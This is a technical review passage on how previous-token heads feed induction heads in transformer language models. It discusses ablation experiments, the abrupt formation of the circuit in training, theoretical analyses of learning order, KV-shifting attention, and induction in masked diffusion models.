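The corrected diagram, the Redwood replication and path patching all suggest that induction heads can use more than one earlier token. Olsson and colleagues also often saw such heads, which they describe as making a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens. This changes what a previous-token head contributes, and therefore what a test should look for.

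*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* examines the small two-layer model supplied with TransformerLens, whose previous-token head is L0H3. The test text has the form A X B … C X D … A X, with random tokens. An induction head that matches only X can't tell whether B or D should come next. To choose B, the model has to use the A before the last X. The post then lengthens the shared middle part, which moves the distinguishing token further back:

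| Length of repeated sequence | Probability of B | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no shared tokens) | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

The preference for B shrinks steadily and disappears at length 6. This is consistent with the range of another first-layer head, L0H0, which attends to the last four or five tokens, most strongly to the one two positions back.

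The post tested which heads mattered by changing the final A to C, which made D the right answer, and then restoring the original output of one head at a time. At length 3, restoring either L0H3 or L0H0 brought back much of the preference for B. At lengths 4 and 5, L0H0 mattered most and L0H3 much less.

The experiment can't show that the previous-token head stops being part of the circuit for longer sequences. The two versions of the text are identical up to the final A or C, and heads can't attend to later tokens, so the tags at B and D are the same in both. Restoring a head's output can therefore reveal only what it contributes after that point, which is mainly the induction head's query. At length 3, L0H3 marks the last X as following A. At length 4, the token before the last one is a shared token, so L0H3 has nothing useful to add there, though it may still be helping with the keys at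 B and D.

A previous-token head can feed an induction head through Q-composition as well as K-composition. A test restricted to keys will miss Q-composition, and a test that changes only the end of the text will miss K-composition.

### Removing previous-token heads

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether induction needs these heads, but the result depends on how they are removed. The ablations that Olsson and colleagues published set a head's output to zero but keep all later heads' attention patterns as they were. They can't answer the question because a previous-token head helps induction mainly by changing where a later head attends, and keeping the patterns fixed hides that effect. A full ablation lets the later patterns change. Comparing the two shows how much of a head's effect comes from changing later attention.

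The choice of replacement output also matters, because setting an output to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer to substitute the output from another, similar text. In one of their experiments, GPT-2 small continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6, which attends mainly one position back, lowered this to 82.5%, while giving the head an input with a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The head seems to help the model recognise that some number came before the hyphen, and noise destroys that information while another number preserves it. The example also shows that a previous-token head can be useful for something other than induction.

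*Spectral Probe-Circuits* used full ablation with zeros on its three larger models. It removed all the heads that passed its previous-token threshold and tested induction on the 2,000 sequences described earlier. The percentages it reports correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
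| Pythia 1B | 8 | 81 (4.05%) | 0 | 88 (4.40%) |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 20 (1.00%) | 0 | 44 (2.20%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 96 (4.80%) | 6 (0.30%) | 26 (1.30%) |

The models were bad at this task to begin with, but they scored far above the roughly 0.01% expected from guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens. The OLMo result is based on 20 correct answers, though, and an ability this fragile might disappear after many kinds of damage. The comparison with random heads is meant to rule out that explanation.

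The values in the last column are identical to the control values in the paper's separate table for removing induction heads. That experiment removed only three or four heads per model, from a different set of layers. Random heads matched to such different groups are unlikely to give the same accuracy to two decimal places in all three models. The paper most likely reused the earlier controls, in which case the previous-token ablation has no proper control.

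The paper's appendix repeats the random-removal control for a larger set of induction heads, with eight new random choices per model. The results varied most in Pythia, where accuracy afterwards ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, so removing random heads could nearly eliminate induction or make it several times better. The range was 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo and 3.85% to 15.6% in OLMoE. None of these choices brought accuracy close to zero in OLMo or OLMoE, which makes the effect of removing previous-token heads look more specific there. However, some of the heads counted as previous-token heads in those two models were also on the list of induction heads, so part of the damage may have come from removing induction heads directly. Pythia has no such overlap, but its control is the least reliable.

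Removing a single previous-token head had little effect. In the paper's 124-million-parameter model, which started from a higher score of 16.1%, removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered the score by at most about 1 percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10. The three previous-token heads did not include L6H9, the model's strongest. Other heads may also have compensated for the missing one, which the next section discusses.

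The group ablations are consistent with the standard circuit, but they are too poorly controlled to establish that these models use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing any ablation with the removal of the same number of random components, and checking whether the ablation affects unrelated behaviour. For previous-token heads, that would mean ablating many random sets of heads from the same layers, excluding induction heads, and measuring loss on ordinary text. It would also help to use a task that the intact model usually gets right, such as continuing a long random sequence when it appears a second time.

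## How previous-token heads form in training, and what can replace them

Induction appears suddenly in training. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which was roughly the first 1–2% of training for the largest models. Over the same period, the gap between the models' loss on the 50th token of a text and their lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.) The only visible bump in the loss curve also occurs during this period.

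### Why the change is abrupt

The usual explanation is that each half of the circuit is of little use without the other. For induction to work, a previous-token head must write a tag and a later head must read it. Early in training both heads are weak, so improving either one barely changes the model's predictions, and the gradients for doing so are small. As one half improves, improvements to the other help predictions more, so the two speed each other up.

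Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with three quantities whose product has to reach a target. In the simplest version, a, b and c are single numbers, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 − abc)²/2. Gradient descent increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. Fixing c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9. In this last case the loss falls smoothly, with no initial plateau.

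This suggests that one could find out which parts of a real circuit slow each other's learning by supplying some of them from the start of training and checking whether the plateau disappears.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The circuit solves the task when a previous-token head copies information about each character to the position of the label after it, and an induction head uses that information to attend to the correct label.

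The model first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gives 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The researchers then retrained the model with chosen activations fixed at ideal values throughout, a technique they call clamping. They fixed activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. A second layer learned much faster on top of finished first-layer weights from a run with the same random starting point than on top of weights from other runs, so the outcome depended on where the weights came from. For these experiments they studied a single induction head:

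| Supplied throughout training | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Perfect attention in the induction head | Smoothly |
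| Everything except the induction head's matching | Almost smoothly |

Learning to look one position back was evidently not the main obstacle. Giving the ideal attention pattern to several first-layer heads also made little difference, but forcing it on all eight slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of the others normally help copy labels.

Supplying the copying as well made the change much shorter. This may be partly due to the method, since the second layer received the tags and the original tokens separately instead of added together in the residual stream, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge makes the task a bit easier. The change remained abrupt because the model still had to learn both matching and output copying.

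They conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Copying can determine when induction appears, though earlier accounts had mostly treated it as easy. Adding more possible labels delayed the abrupt change by slowing the copying, while adding more characters delayed it by slowing the matching. Late induction therefore doesn't by itself show that the previous-token head formed late.

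### Several heads doing the same job

In the fully trained model, first-layer heads 1, 2 and 5 attended to the previous token. When Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. They then tested pairs, leaving just one first-layer head to guide the attention of one second-layer head. Head 2 could support three different induction heads, head 5 could support two, and head 1 could support one. The best pair reached 90% accuracy.

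Removing a single head had hidden the contributions of heads 1 and 5, because the remaining heads compensated for the missing one. The same redundancy could explain why removing individual previous-token heads had so little effect in the 124-million-parameter model discussed in the previous section.

Removing all three heads together lowered accuracy to about 70% when the second layer's values were held fixed, but only to 99.85% when its attention patterns were held fixed. These heads therefore worked almost entirely by directing the second layer's attention, as in the standard circuit. Removing the other five first-layer heads while holding the second layer's attention patterns fixed cut accuracy to 34%, so the induction heads relied on those five for some of the content they copied, which is called V-composition.

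### What theory says about the order

It may seem natural that the first layer has to be ready before the second can use it. Two theoretical analyses find the opposite.

Bietti and colleagues show that three gradient steps can build the induction circuit in a simplified model. The first step trains the induction head's output matrix, the second trains its keys, and the third trains the previous-token head's keys. The theorem assumes this order, so it shows that learning from the top down can work, not that ordinary training must follow it.

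Their experiments, which froze some matrices for the first 300 iterations and trained the others, give more direct support. Training the keys did not help until the output matrix had learned its part. The output matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly, because the correct token was always somewhere in the context. The induction head's keys were also easier to learn before the previous-token head's keys than after them, although training both together helped.

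The previous-token head in these experiments learned to attend to the previous token much sooner at the first 64 positions than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest this happens because the circuit only needs a tag after the first appearance of each trigger character, which usually comes early in the sequence. A partly trained head may therefore score well near the start of a text and badly further on.

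Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive the order in which the circuit's parts form instead of assuming it. Their task gives the model N pairs of items and labels, then asks for the label of one item. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training can change a small two-layer model in only 19 independent ways, however large its matrices are. In experiments, only three of these mattered. One controls the first layer's attention to the previous token, one controls the second layer's matching, and one controls the output.

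When only the output, the matching and the previous-token attention are trainable, they always develop in that order. The output takes time proportional to N, the number of pairs, and the other two take time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes induction take about four times as long to appear.

The second layer can start learning before the first because even an untrained first-layer head passes on a little useful information. Suppose an item is at position 5 and its label is at position 6. At position 6, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the item one sixth of its attention. At the next label, in position 8, it gives the item only one eighth. The correct label therefore receives more information about the item than any other label does, and the second layer can learn to use this difference to find it. Once it does, the first layer gets a strong gradient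 toward attending to the previous token and soon learns to do so.

This may also explain why perfect previous-token attention helped so little in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. With only two pairs, an untrained head at a label already gives half or a quarter of its attention to the character just before it. In a long text, this initial attention is much weaker, so supplying perfect previous-token attention might save more training time.

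The proof of the order makes strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, all input vectors are at right angles to each other, and the question always concerns the last pair. Muşat and colleagues also count each part as present once its parameter reaches 1/2, which is a low bar for the previous-token head. At position 20, a value of 1/2 raises the attention a label gives to its item only from 5% to about 8%. The theorem therefore establishes the order of the three parts' early growth, but not the order in which they begin to work well.

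Neither theory includes the other ways a model can use previous-token heads in ordinary text, such as to help it recognise that a number came before a hyphen. A language model could develop such a head for one of these uses and later use it for induction.

### Timing in a larger model

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports timings for a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text for 17,600 steps. Five induction heads crossed a specialisation threshold at step 840 on average, and nine previous-token heads at step 1,556. The measurement can't establish which half of the circuit worked first, although the order looks like the one the theories predict.

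The paper records each head's output at the last position of 2,000 test sequences and calculates the effective number of directions in which those outputs differ. A head crosses the threshold when this number reaches 15. The measure doesn't show where the head attends or whether another head uses its output. Some first-layer heads in the Pythia models score around 60 before training because their random attention takes in many different tokens. The paper also labels heads by what they do at the end of training, so a head labeled an induction head may have been doing something else at step 840.

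The averages also obscure the fact that the earliest previous-token heads and the earliest induction heads both crossed the threshold at step 800. The model's 89 checkpoints are about 200 steps apart, so they can't show which came first within that interval. One previous-token head can be enough for induction to begin, and later ones raise the average without indicating when the first began to work. One of the nine previous-token heads didn't cross until step 4,600, and the other eight crossed at about step 1,175 on average.

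For its three larger models, the paper instead uses the heads' attention to determine when they formed. Both kinds of head formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. This agrees with the early window that Olsson and colleagues found, but again doesn't show which kind formed first.

Singh and colleagues ran a better test in their small model. They took checkpoints from a normal training run, gave one head its ideal attention pattern, and measured how well the rest of the circuit performed. Performance improved earlier in training when they supplied the induction head's attention than when they supplied the previous-token head's. Output copying was therefore ready before the rest of the circuit, as both theories predict. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the matching or the previous-token head formed first, and nobody seems to have settled this in a language model.

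### Building the shift into the architecture

An induction head has to attend to the token after a match, so the model needs a way to shift information by one position. A previous-token head provides this shift by carrying information about A forward to B1, the token after it. The attention mechanism itself can also provide the shift.

In the "smeared key" models of Olsson and colleagues, each key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the one before:

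new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own. When it is 0, the key at B1 is the key for A, so a query from A2 matches it directly. The values are unchanged, so the head still copies B. A single head can then perform induction by itself, which is why in-context learning could appear in the one-layer models mentioned in the first section. Two-layer models with smeared keys also developed in-context learning earlier than usual.

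Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extend the idea to values:

new K = α₁K + α₂ · Shift(K)

new V = β₁V + β₂ · Shift(V)

Shift moves every vector one position later, and each head learns the four coefficients. Setting α₂ and β₁ to 1 and the others to 0 gives induction. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer with a single head can perform an idealised version of induction exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with is only approximate and uses vectors twice as long.

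They also trained models of about 20 million parameters on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. A standard one-layer model largely failed to learn induction. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned it perfectly, but the model with shifting learned much faster. A standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

These results show that induction needs the one-position shift but not a previous-token head. They are weaker evidence about how much the shift helps ordinary language modelling through induction. A 2.9-billion-parameter model with KV shifting averaged 38.6% on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for a standard model. At 19 billion parameters, the averages were 38.8% with shifting and 38.1% without. Xu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, but they repeated a smaller comparison, at 1.5 billion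 parameters, with five random seeds, and shifting gave a lower training loss every time.

The coefficients in the 2.9-billion-parameter model suggest that induction is only part of the reason. Of its 128 pairs of keys and values, 17 combined a mostly shifted key with a mostly unshifted value, as induction requires. Another 9 did the reverse, and the remaining 102 took the key and value mainly from the same token. Counting the previous-token heads in matched models with and without shifting would test whether the built-in shift makes such heads rarer.

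### Finding the next position by arithmetic

A standard transformer can also do induction without a previous-token head, by shifting the query. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out this route alongside the usual one. It relies on a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. For the sequence A1 B1 … A2, it works like this:

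1. At A2, the duplicate-token head attends to A1 because both positions hold the same token.
2. It copies A1's position vector into the residual stream at A2. If A1 is at position 5, the stream now contains "this token also occurred at position 5".
3. The induction head turns this into a query for position 6, which matches the position vector at B1.
4. It copies B as usual.

This is Q-composition, and the key at B1 has to encode only B1's own position, not the token before it. One likely weakness is that when A has occurred several times, the duplicate-token head writes a blend of those positions, which the induction head then has to separate.

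The route requires position information that a head can copy. GPT-2's position vectors provide this, and sinusoidal ones would too. Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so the values contain no position information unless an earlier layer has computed it and written it to the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't add position information to the residual stream either, so they can't use this route.

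It is less clear whether trained models rely on this route. Olsson and colleagues mention evidence for it in GPT-2 but don't say how much of the model's induction it accounts for. Li and colleagues focus on its similarity to a theory of human memory, and the similar behaviour they find in trained heads doesn't show which route those heads use. GPT-2 small also uses the standard route, since heads 4.11 and 2.2 affect the keys of its induction heads. If a model has both routes, some induction could survive the removal of every previous-token head. Replacing the duplicate-token head's output at A2 and checking whether the induction head still attends to B1 would help measure how much of the induction depends on this route.

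### Using the token on the other side

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small models of this kind without MLP layers, along with matching models that predict the next token. They tested the models on a sequence of 256 random tokens followed by a copy of itself, with some tokens hidden.

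In the sequence X B Y … X ? Y, the question mark is a hidden token. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about X at both B and the question mark, and a next-token head adds information about Y at both. Induction heads in the second layer compare this information, attend from the question mark to B, and copy B. The same circuit works when X B Y comes after X ? Y. In two-layer models, repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token by 4.13 nats when X B Y came first and by 4.07 nats when it came second.

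In an ordinary model, the induction head can build its query from the current token, but it can't do this when that token is hidden. The first-layer heads, including the previous-token head, therefore have to supply the query at the gap as well as the key at B, so the circuit uses both Q-composition and K-composition.

Catruna and Radoi removed these heads one at a time in six models, whose induction scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.7 nats. Removing the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and removing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. In another test, one earlier passage matched only the token to the left of the gap, and another matched only the token to the right. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right-hand match, and removing the next-token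 head shifted it towards the answer supported by the left-hand match.

Either neighbour can therefore guide the copying, though having both works better. With four tokens visible to the left of the gap and none immediately to the right, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 nats, below the 3.46 of the matching next-token models. With four visible on each side, the diffusion models scored 4.39. These are small models tested on random tokens, and it is not yet known whether large diffusion models use the same circuit on ordinary text.
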